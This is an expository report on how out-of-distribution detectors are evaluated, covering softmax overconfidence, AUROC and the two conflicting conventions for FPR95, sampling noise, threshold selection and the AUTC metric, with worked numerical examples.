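# Evaluation metrics and benchmark realism in out-of-distribution detection research

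## What a novelty detector does and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into a few known types. In a clinic, it will eventually receive a photograph of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. The model has no way to answer "none of these", so it names one of its types. A novelty detector runs alongside the model and gives every input a novelty score, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and the rest are outliers.

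*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). It also introduced much of the usual method for testing detectors, which reuses datasets that other researchers collected for other purposes.

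### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

An image classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class it was trained to recognize. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities add up to one across the known classes, whatever the picture shows. Because the exponential grows so fast, modest gaps between logits become large gaps between probabilities. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 97.6 percent, and doubling them to 10, 2 and 0 raises it to 99.96 percent.

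This arithmetic does not depend on whether the network has seen similar inputs before. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91 percent. They wrote that classifiers often "fail silently," assigning high probabilities to badly wrong answers.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common family of networks must give high-confidence predictions on some inputs far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is scaled up, it crosses finitely many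 regions and then stays in the last one, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the scaling. The top probability therefore approaches 100 percent. The theorem holds for almost every direction, under a condition on the weights that an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to violate.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Their experiments matter more for practice. They scaled up noise images until the network was nearly certain, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, was still more than 95 percent confident on 99.9 percent of them. The same kind of network averaged 80 percent confidence on photographs of house numbers, all of which it misclassified because it has no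 class for digits.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows the mechanism in one dimension, using small ReLU networks fitted to the curve x² between −3 and 3. The network extends its final straight segment past the last training point. If that segment is tangent to the curve at x = 3, the network outputs 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100, using the same operations that produce its accurate answers.

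### Score, threshold and action

The network that averaged 80 percent confidence on house numbers averaged 95 percent on its own CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel based their baseline on this difference. The 80 percent is far too high, and the probability is a poor measure of how likely the answer is to be right, but it still tends to be lower for outliers, which is enough to make it useful for detection.

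In the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a detector computes a score S(x) for the input x and raises an alarm when S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. Raising λ produces fewer false alarms but more missed outliers. Whoever builds the surrounding system decides what happens after an alarm. Hein and colleagues mention a self-driving car that switches to its other sensors and a diagnosis system that refers the case to a doctor for checking. The system might also discard the prediction and stop.

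Four detectors recur throughout the literature:

- Maximum softmax probability, the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline, takes the probability of the top class and treats a low value as a sign of novelty.
- ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses the same probability after dividing the logits by a constant (the "temperature", as high as 1,000) and nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability, a nudge that tends to affect in-distribution images more.
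- The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how widely the training features spread in each direction.
- The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measures the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th closest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

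Several of these papers define a confidence score that is high for familiar inputs, so the novelty score is its negative. Simple older methods are still in use, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) includes maximum softmax probability and nearest neighbours in its comparisons.

### A standard test, step by step

The test uses one dataset as familiar data and another as unknown data, together called a dataset pair. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, including beavers and lawn-mowers. SVHN, or Street View House Numbers (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011, *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*), consists of digits cropped from Google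 Street View photographs. ImageNet, in its usual version, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and Tiny ImageNet is a subset with 200 of those categories.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar side and SVHN as the unknown, the test runs like this:

1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Pass the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through it and record a novelty score for each. The network has never seen these images, but they come from the same source as its training data.
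3. Do the same with the 26,032 images of the SVHN test set, ignoring which digit each one shows.
4. Pool the 36,032 scores and label each one by its origin: SVHN means outlier, CIFAR-10 means in-distribution.
5. Measure how well the scores separate the two labels.

The last step no longer uses the ten animal and vehicle classes. It is a binary classification problem in which the correct answer is the name of the source dataset. The same procedure can also be applied to text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on film reviews and used product reviews as outliers, and they ran a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text over tweets.

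Lee and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test on a 34-layer network. When the threshold let 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images through without an alarm, maximum softmax probability flagged 32.47 percent of the SVHN images. Applied to the full test sets, those rates give these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN image (outlier) | 8,453 true positives | 17,579 false negatives | 26,032 |
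| CIFAR-10 image (in-distribution) | 500 false positives | 9,500 true negatives | 10,000 |

Three ratios follow from the table. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of outliers that the detector flags, is 8,453 out of 26,032, or 32.5 percent. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, is 500 out of 10,000, or 5 percent. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, is 8,453 out of 8,953, or 94.4 percent.

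The TPR and FPR each describe one row of the table, so they don't depend on how many images of each kind are in the pool. Precision combines both rows, and it is high here largely because 72 percent of the pool is SVHN, a proportion set only by the sizes of the two test sets. Plain accuracy has the same weakness, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against it. The detector in the table is right on 49.8 percent of the images, while one that always raised an alarm would be right on 72 percent.

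Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, so two columns with the same heading can hold different quantities. The definitions above make outliers the positive class, as Zhang and colleagues do. Liang, Lee, Sun and their colleagues make in-distribution images the positive class, so a "false positive" in their tables is an outlier that the detector accepted as in-distribution. Under their convention, the same counts give a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 67.5 percent. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention, and some that never state which class is positive.

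The trained network also affects the result. Sun and colleagues ran maximum softmax probability on this same pair with an 18-layer network and caught 40.3 percent of the SVHN images at 5 percent false alarms, while Lee and colleagues caught 32.5 percent at the same rate. An eight-point gap between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the detectors, so comparisons are safest between rows that share a network.

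### Three choices behind every result

The most common summary of the scores is AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. In the test that produced the table, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 89.88 percent, but it missed two thirds of the house numbers at the threshold used there. Another common summary, FPR95, fixes the TPR at 95 percent and reports the resulting false alarm rate.

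Someone also has to choose the detector's threshold and other settings, and may use outliers to do so. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and the size of its pixel perturbation using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, and reported results on the rest. Lee and colleagues also tuned on 1,000 images each from the in-distribution and outlier datasets, though they tried a version that needed no outlier sample as well. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) splits the SVHN test set, with 5,000 images available for calibrating the detector and the other 21,032 used for scoring it. The two parts share no images, but both consist of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter method, tuning on Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear among the test outliers. Sun and colleagues set their threshold from in-distribution images alone. Detectors in use normally have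 to be set up this way, because no sample of the outliers they will meet is available.

Researchers must also choose which inputs represent the unknown. Zhang and colleagues group the outlier datasets for CIFAR-10 by difficulty. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are "near" outliers because they also show distinct objects, while digits, textures and scenery are "far" outliers and should be easier to detect. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses that grouping. Even among the far sets, the choice of dataset can reverse the ranking of detectors. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues, with 5 percent of in-distribution images flagged, the Mahalanobis detector caught 90.8 percent of the SVHN digits and the nearest-neighbour detector caught 72.0 percent. On the scene photographs of Places365, the Mahalanobis detector caught 16.5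 percent and the nearest-neighbour detector 52.2 percent.

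## The two standard scores: AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95 percent true positives

The comparison of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors used thresholds that flagged 5 percent of in-distribution images. Other thresholds would trade off missed outliers and false alarms differently. AUROC and FPR95 each summarize this trade-off in one number, and both come from the ROC curve.

### From ten scores to a curve

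Suppose a detector gives the ten scores below to five outliers and five in-distribution inputs. The threshold starts above every score, so nothing raises an alarm, and then drops one score at a time. Each row gives the two rates once the threshold has reached that score.

| Threshold | Input with that score | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | outlier | 20% | 0% |
| 8.4 | outlier | 40% | 0% |
| 7.7 | in-distribution | 40% | 20% |
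| 6.9 | outlier | 60% | 20% |
| 6.1 | outlier | 80% | 20% |
| 5.2 | in-distribution | 80% | 40% |
| 4.6 | outlier | 100% | 40% |
| 3.3 | in-distribution | 100% | 60% |
| 2.5 | in-distribution | 100% | 80% |
| 1.2 | in-distribution | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left and moves up one step for each outlier and right one step for each in-distribution input. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up and then straight across. The curve of a detector that scores at random roughly follows the diagonal, deviating from it only by chance.

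AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the share of outlier and in-distribution pairs that the detector puts in the right order, with a tied pair counting as half. The ten scores here form 25 such pairs. The outliers at 9.1 and 8.4 score above all five in-distribution inputs, those at 6.9 and 6.1 score above four each, and the one at 4.6 scores above three. The detector therefore orders 21 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 84 percent. The area is the same because each in-distribution input adds a column one fifth wide, with a height equal to the share of outliers that score above it, so adding up the columns gives the share of correct pairs.

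FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the highest threshold that catches at least 95 percent of the outliers. With only five outliers, the TPR moves in steps of 20 points, so the threshold has to fall to 4.6 and catch all of them. At that threshold the detector also flags two of the five in-distribution inputs, so FPR95 is 40 percent. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors that monitor reinforcement-learning agents, uses the same rule. A detector that scores inputs at random gets an AUROC of about 50 percent but an FPR95 of about 95 percent, because it has to flag about 95 percent of all inputs to catch 95 percent of the outliers.

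Both numbers depend only on the order of the scores, so cubing all ten would change neither. This makes it possible to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as one that produces probabilities between 0 and 1 and another that produces distances in the thousands.

The proportion of outliers doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95 either. If we copy each of the five in-distribution scores 100 times, outliers fall from half of the test set to about 1 percent. At a threshold of 4.6, the detector now flags 200 of 500 in-distribution inputs, which is still 40 percent. It orders 2,100 of 2,500 pairs correctly, which is still 84 percent. Because neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate depends on the mix, the curve doesn't change, and researchers can compare results on SVHN with results on a much smaller outlier set. But precision at that threshold falls from 5 real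 outliers in 7 alarms to 5 in 205, which neither score reflects.

### The best curve any detector could have

The best possible ROC curve depends on two probability densities. Let p_id(x) be the density of an input x under the in-distribution source, and p_ood(x) its density under the outlier source. Flagging x adds p_id(x) to the false-positive rate and p_ood(x) to the true-positive rate. A detector therefore gets the highest true-positive rate for a given false-positive rate by flagging inputs in descending order of the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) until it reaches that false-positive rate.

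An example shows why. Suppose dark images make up 1 percent of in-distribution inputs and 40 percent of outliers, grainy images 9 percent and 45 percent, and clear images 90 percent and 15 percent. The FPR can be at most 9 percent. A detector that flags only the grainy images reaches that limit and catches 45 percent of the outliers. One that flags every dark image and eight ninths of the grainy ones has the same FPR but catches 80 percent. Replacing flagged images with ones that have a lower ratio always catches fewer outliers at the same FPR.

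By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the likelihood ratio has the highest possible TPR at every FPR. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to out-of-distribution detection. The likelihood ratio's ROC curve is nowhere below that of any other score. AUROC and FPR95 depend on a score only through its ROC curve, so the likelihood ratio is the best score for both.

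The formula depends on p_ood, so a detector built from training data alone relies on an assumption about p_ood, whether or not its designers think of it that way. For instance, ranking inputs by how rare they are under p_id is optimal if outliers are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, but there is no particular reason to expect that of house numbers or scenery. The optimal score changes with the outlier dataset, which makes it less surprising that the Mahalanobis detector wins on SVHN and loses on Places365. The ratio also doesn't include the classifier's labels or mistakes, so a novelty detector that is ideal in this sense need not be good at spotting wrong answers.

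### An idealised detector

Real score distributions are irregular, so this example uses smooth ones to make the arithmetic easier to follow. In-distribution scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outlier scores follow one with mean 2.33 and the same standard deviation. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At a threshold t, the FPR is 1 − Φ(t) and the TPR is Φ(2.33 − t).

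AUROC follows from the pair-counting meaning. Take a random outlier score minus a random in-distribution score. The difference is normal with mean 2.33 and standard deviation √2, and it is positive with probability Φ(2.33/√2), or 95 percent. For FPR95, the threshold has to sit 1.645 standard deviations below the outlier mean, at 0.685, and 25 percent of in-distribution scores are higher than that. The rest of the curve looks like this:

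| FPR | Threshold | Outliers caught (TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 75% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 85% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 99% |

If the scores of ordinary inputs and outliers follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 95 percent misses half of the outliers when its threshold allows false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary inputs. AUROC therefore should not be read as the share of inputs the detector classifies correctly. No other rule based on the same score would do better, because the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a single threshold already catches as many outliers as possible at any given false-alarm rate.

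The AUROC looks so much better because it is the mean TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100 percent, all weighted equally. Half of that weight goes to thresholds that flag more than half of all ordinary inputs. Hardly anybody would use such thresholds, yet they contribute 49.9 of this detector's 95.0 points, and almost any reasonably good detector would get nearly as many from them. The thresholds with an FPR below 1 percent can contribute at most 1 point, and here they contribute less than 0.4.

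One alternative is partial AUROC, which counts only the area under the curve up to some maximum FPR. Dividing that area by the maximum FPR gives the average TPR over the range. For the idealised detector, this average is about 38 percent for FPRs up to 1 percent and about 60 percent for FPRs up to 5 percent. Partial AUROC comes from the evaluation of medical tests, where some false-positive rates are plainly unacceptable. Related versions restrict the curve to high true-positive rates, or restrict both rates.

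Partial AUROC still requires choosing a band, and there is no general rule for doing so. If the ROC curves of two detectors cross, a small change in the band can change which detector scores higher. This is appropriate, because the better detector depends on how many false alarms are tolerable, but partial AUROC loses some of the convenience that made AUROC popular.

### Two quantities called FPR95

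So far outliers have been the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs the detector flags by mistake when it is set to catch 95 percent of outliers. In papers that make in-distribution inputs the positive class, FPR95 is instead the share of outliers that get past a detector set to accept 95 percent of ordinary inputs.

The two meanings of FPR95 use different points on the ROC curve. In this report's terms, the first fixes the TPR at 95 percent and reports the FPR. The second fixes the FPR at 5 percent and reports 100 percent minus the TPR. In the list of ten scores, the first meaning gave 40 percent. For the second, the detector must accept all five in-distribution inputs, so the threshold must be just above 7.7. The outliers at 6.9, 6.1 and 4.6 fall below it, so FPR95 is 60 percent.

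The idealised detector hides the difference, since its two bells have the same width and both readings come out at 25 percent. Outliers often vary more than familiar inputs do. If their scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the readings separate:

| | Outliers with mean 2.33, standard deviation 1 | Outliers with mean 4, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 95% | 96% |
| FPR95, outliers positive | 25% | 24% |
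| FPR95, in-distribution positive | 25% | 12% |
| Outliers caught at 1% false alarms | 50% | 80% |

A paper could correctly report either 24 percent or 12 percent for the second detector, depending on which class it treats as positive. The gap can be much larger. If 94 percent of outliers score above every in-distribution input and the other 6 percent score below every one, FPR95 is 6 percent with in-distribution inputs as positives and 100 percent with outliers as positives. In the second case, the threshold has to drop below the whole in-distribution sample to catch 95 percent of the outliers.

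AUROC has no such ambiguity. Swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

Both conventions are in current use. Among papers from 2026, *OOD-RL-Bench* and Paplhám and colleagues make outliers positive. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, make in-distribution examples positive. So does *EulerLoRA* (2026), which uses the familiar pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN to test a method for fine-tuning image classifiers. *EulerLoRA* reports the number well, because it names the positive class and gives the exact rule for a finite sample, which is the lowest false-positive rate among all thresholds that accept at least 95 percent of in-distribution examples. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) defines FPR95 only as the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95 percent, which fits either convention.

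*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) calls the two versions of the metric FPR95_OOD and FPR95_ID, and notes that papers cite one another while switching between them without saying so. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) writes FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD is its category of outliers. This notation is clumsy but unambiguous. Neither paper's notation has become standard.

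Software libraries also differ in how they label the two classes. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels outliers 1 and in-distribution inputs 0. The detectors library assigns the opposite labels before looking up the false-positive rate at a TPR of 0.95.

Even careful definitions can mislead a reader who knows only one of the conventions. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of outliers that a detector wrongly takes for in-distribution inputs, but then describes it as a measure of "false alarms", although these errors are missed alarms under its own definition.

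Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, explain AUROC as the chance that an outlier gets a higher anomaly score than an in-distribution input. They define FPR95 with in-distribution inputs as positives, which is legitimate. But their comparisons use the OpenOOD software of Zhang and colleagues, who treat outliers as positives, so the definition in the text may not match the numbers in the tables. For maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they report an FPR95 of 25.43 percent. Sun and colleagues, who also used an 18-layer network, accepted 59.7 percent of SVHN images as in-distribution when 5 percent of in-distribution images were wrongly rejected. The networks were trained differently, which could explain some of the gap. A difference in convention could also explain some of it, but the two figures alone are not enough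 to tell how much.

A few other measures are equivalent to the version of FPR95 that treats in-distribution inputs as positive. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats outliers as positive and reports TPR5, the share of outliers detected when 5 percent of in-distribution inputs are wrongly flagged. Liang and colleagues, among others, have reported the true-negative rate at 95 percent TPR, with in-distribution inputs as positive. Apart from rounding and ties, both measures equal 100 percent minus the in-distribution version of FPR95, so some results that look incompatible can be converted. Converting between the two meanings of FPR95 is possible only if the paper also supplies the scores or the curve.

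### Why FPR95 is noisy

If the lowest outlier in the list of ten scores had scored 1.0 instead of 4.6, AUROC would fall from 84 to 72 percent, because that outlier would lose the three pairs it had won. FPR95 would jump from 40 to 100 percent.

Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove its cause. With 100 outliers, the threshold must be low enough to include 95 of them, so it sits at the sixth-lowest outlier score. Any scores above the threshold could change without affecting FPR95, as long as they stayed above it. FPR95 therefore depends on the lower tail of the outlier sample, where there are the fewest points.

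For the idealised detector tested on 100 outliers, the measured TPR at a fixed threshold has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points near 95 percent. Near that point on the curve, raising TPR by one point raises FPR by about 3 points. The standard error of FPR95 is therefore about 6.7 points, even with unlimited in-distribution inputs, compared with about 1 point for AUROC. For the detector with the wider outlier scores, the curve is flatter there, so raising TPR by one point raises FPR by about 6 points and the standard error of FPR95 is about 13 points. With only 100 outliers, a five-point difference in FPR95 between two detectors would be very weak evidence that one is better.

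When in-distribution inputs are the positive class, the threshold comes from the tail of the in-distribution sample, which is usually large. Rozumnyi and colleagues set theirs on 48,365 ImageNet validation images, so sampling error barely affects it. Their outlier set has 655 images that ImageNet's original labellers had put into the wrong category and that, on inspection, belong to none of its 1,000 classes. The remaining uncertainty in the false-positive rate is the standard error of a percentage measured on n outlier images, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p, which is never more than 1/(2√n). With 655 images that is at most 1.95 points, or a 95 percent confidence interval of less than 3.9 points either way.

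They also checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger outlier datasets in their comparison and recomputing FPR95 on each subset. The results had a standard deviation of 1.39 to 1.80 points, and their average came within 0.13 points of the figure for the full dataset. A small outlier set therefore makes this version of FPR95 less precise but doesn't push it up or down. A set this small is enough to show that their dataset, on which the best detector for their most accurate ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 65.0 percent, is harder than the next hardest, at 48.2 percent. Based on that formula alone, it would not be enough to rank two detectors two points apart. If both detectors score the same images, though, their errors may largely coincide, and a paired comparison could distinguish the detectors.

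Mislabelled test images are a separate problem that more data won't fix. Some popular outlier sets for ImageNet contain pictures that do belong to ImageNet classes, and Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that a detector is marked wrong for correctly accepting one of them. If a tenth of the "outliers" in the idealised test were really in-distribution inputs, AUROC would drop from 95 to about 90.5 percent. FPR95 with outliers positive would rise from 25 to about 56 percent, because the detector could no longer reach a TPR of 95 percent without flagging many of the mislabelled inputs, which look exactly like the inputs it should accept. With in-distribution inputs positive, FPR95 would rise only to about 32 percent.

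### Ninety-five is a convention

The 95 percent level is a convention rather than a mathematical requirement. The maritime paper uses the general term "FPR-N" and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* uses "TPRN", and each then chooses a value for N. *OOD-RL-Bench* justifies its choice by citing earlier benchmarks that report the same measure. That is a fair reason, because a shared level makes papers comparable, but it doesn't take into account how much harm a missed outlier or a false alarm would do in a particular system.

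The choice can decide which detector looks better. These are the false-positive rates of the two bell-curve detectors, with outliers positive, at four levels of TPR:

| Required TPR | Outliers with mean 2.33, standard deviation 1 | Outliers with mean 4, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 14.7% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| 99% | 49.9% | 74.3% |

At a true-positive rate of 90 percent, the second detector has half as many false alarms as the first, but at 99 percent it has 50 percent more. At 95 percent they have nearly the same number, only because their ROC curves happen to cross near that point, at an FPR of about 25 percent. If the false-positive rate must be kept to 1 percent, one detector catches 50 percent of outliers and the other 80 percent. Yet a researcher who saw only the AUROCs (95 and 96) and the FPR95s (25 and 24) would reasonably conclude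 that the detectors were interchangeable.

### What each is good for

AUROC and FPR95 constrain each other only loosely. Treating outliers as the positive class, if FPR95 is f, the ROC curve is below a 95 percent true-positive rate to the left of f and at or above it to the right. The area under the curve therefore lies between 0.95(1 − f) and 1 − 0.05f. For example, an FPR95 of 50 percent is compatible with any AUROC from 47.5 to 97.5 percent.

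In published results, similar AUROCs can accompany very different FPR95s. *OOD-RL-Bench* injects faults into a simulated lunar lander and compares scores from faulty runs to scores from clean runs at the same time step. The highest AUROC was 91.9 percent for a stuck actuator and 92.7 percent for altered dynamics, which suggests that the two faults are about equally easy to detect. But the detectors with those AUROCs had FPR95s of 50.9 and 17.0 percent. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between datasets. Among 21 detectors, the best AUROC was 84.2 percent on their own dataset and 83.3 percent on IN1k-OOD, the next hardest, so theirs was marginally easier by that measure. However, the best FPR95 was 16.8 points higher on their dataset, which made it harder by that measure.

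The two measures can also rank detectors in opposite orders. In the CIFAR-10 results of Stoica and colleagues, averaged over four outlier datasets, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.68 percent and an FPR95 of 31.54 percent. The energy score, which combines all of the logits instead of using only the top probability, had a slightly better AUROC of 90.98 percent but a much worse FPR95 of 42.15 percent. Their own method had the highest average AUROC in the table, 93.50 percent, with an FPR95 of 25.80 percent. The fDBD method, which estimates how close an input lies to the classifier's decision boundaries, had a lower AUROC of 93.16 percent but a better FPR95 of 23.81 percent.

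The usual argument for AUROC is that it doesn't require a threshold. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) argues that no particular decision boundary can therefore bias the comparison, and notes that the OpenOOD leaderboard reports AUROC. Not needing a threshold matters most in research on general-purpose detectors, where nobody knows yet what system the detector will be used in or how many false alarms its operators will tolerate. AUROC also uses every score in the test, so it varies less on small samples, and it means the same thing in every paper. Its weakness is that it averages over the whole curve. Once detectors score in the high nineties, much of the remaining difference between them may lie in a narrow part of the curve that barely affects the average.

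FPR95 measures a detector's false-positive rate at one threshold. An engineer can decide whether a system can tolerate false alarms on a quarter of ordinary inputs, but can't make that decision from an AUROC of 95 percent. Stoica and colleagues recommend FPR95 for safety-critical settings because it measures the risk of accepting outliers while the system still accepts most ordinary inputs. Their argument fits the in-distribution version, which is also the more realistic of the two because designers can usually estimate the false-alarm rate from familiar data alone. The outlier version suits systems that must catch nearly all outliers, provided that the test outliers resemble the ones the system will meet.

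Reporting both numbers, as most of these papers do, is better than reporting only one, though the two bell-curve detectors show that both numbers can agree and still fail to reflect a large difference between detectors. The full ROC curve, or a short table of TPRs at FPRs of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent, takes little more space. Neither would still provide a threshold to use in deployment, because the outlier version of FPR95 sets its threshold from the scores of the test outliers, and the threshold for a point on the ROC curve is whichever one produced the point's rates on the test data.

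## Choosing one threshold before the outliers are known

A detector in use has one threshold, and somebody has to set it before the outliers arrive. Benchmark researchers already have the outliers, so they can set the threshold with information that an operator would lack. How much they know depends on the data they use:

| Data used to set the threshold | Example | Could an operator do this? |
|---|---|---|
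| The test outliers themselves | Find the threshold that catches 95 percent of the SVHN test images | No |
| Other samples of the same dataset | Set it on 1,000 SVHN images, test on the rest | Only with a sample of the outliers to come |
| A different outlier dataset | Set it on CIFAR-100, test on SVHN | Yes |
| In-distribution data alone | Flag 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images, test on SVHN | Yes |

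A threshold set on the test outliers fits even the chance features of that sample. Setting it on held-back images avoids this, but the threshold is still fitted to house numbers. The last two rows are the only ones where the detector is tested on a kind of outlier that wasn't used to set its threshold.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) calls access to a small set of outliers the "best-case scenario" and says that the literature seldom addresses how to choose a threshold. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) makes much the same complaint.

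### A new threshold for every dataset

When outliers are the positive class, FPR95 is measured at the threshold that detects 95% of them, so it belongs in the first row of the table. *OOD-RL-Bench*, for example, sets a separate threshold for each type of fault. An operator can't do this, because inputs don't arrive labelled with the dataset or fault they came from.

This also makes averages of FPR95 misleading. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 5 percent on one outlier dataset and 45 percent on another, for an average of 25 percent, with the same in-distribution images used for both. Any single threshold that catches 95 percent of each dataset can be no higher than the lower of the two thresholds, so it flags at least 45 percent of in-distribution images. The operator's false-alarm rate is therefore the highest FPR95 among the datasets, not the average. The other version of FPR95, which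 treats in-distribution inputs as positives, doesn't have this problem because it uses the same threshold for every outlier dataset.

AUROC also avoids this problem, since it doesn't require choosing a threshold. A high AUROC therefore shows only that good thresholds exist for a given dataset pair, not that anyone could find one in advance or that the same threshold would work for several kinds of outlier.

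### Equal AUROC, different separation

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues think AUROC also doesn't show how hard it is to choose a threshold. They simulated scores for nine detectors, in three groups of three. Within each group, the AUROCs matched to four decimal places, at 100 percent in the first, just over 95 percent in the second and almost 85 percent in the third.

The histograms of the scores looked very different. One of the perfect detectors left a wide gap between the scores of in-distribution inputs and outliers, so almost any threshold in the middle would work. Another left hardly any gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold would make it perform badly. One detector in the 95 percent group was similarly sensitive. A threshold slightly too low would flag many in-distribution inputs, and one slightly too high would miss a large share of the outliers. In the 85 percent group, one detector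 spread its in-distribution scores evenly over the whole range, yet it had the best results of the three on two other standard measures.

Their remedy is a new measure, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. Let FPR(t) be the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags at threshold t, and FNR(t) the share of outliers that it misses. Plotting each against t gives two curves, and AUTC is the average of the areas under them:

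- AUFPR = ∫₀¹ FPR(t) dt
- AUFNR = ∫₀¹ FNR(t) dt
- AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every in-distribution input a score of 0 and every outlier a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0. A detector whose scores don't separate the two at all gets 0.5, and one that gives every outlier 0 and every in-distribution input 1 gets 1. AUTC doesn't depend on the number of outliers or on which class is positive.

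The formula has a simpler form. An in-distribution input with a score of 0.3 raises an alarm at every threshold up to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the total before averaging. AUFPR is therefore just the mean in-distribution score, and by the same reasoning AUFNR is 1 minus the mean outlier score. This gives

AUTC = (1 − (mean outlier score − mean in-distribution score)) / 2.

AUTC measures only the distance between the average in-distribution score and the average outlier score, not how much the two distributions overlap. If a detector gives every in-distribution input 0.5 and every outlier 0.6, it separates them perfectly, but its AUTC is 0.45, not much better than chance. Stretching the scale so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1 lowers the AUTC to 0, the best possible value, although the detector ranks every input as before.

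Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on scaling and note that AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although one may do far more harm. They recommend reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by severity. AUTC also rewards scores near 0 and 1, which may be the wrong goal for anyone who wants the score to be the probability that an input is an outlier.

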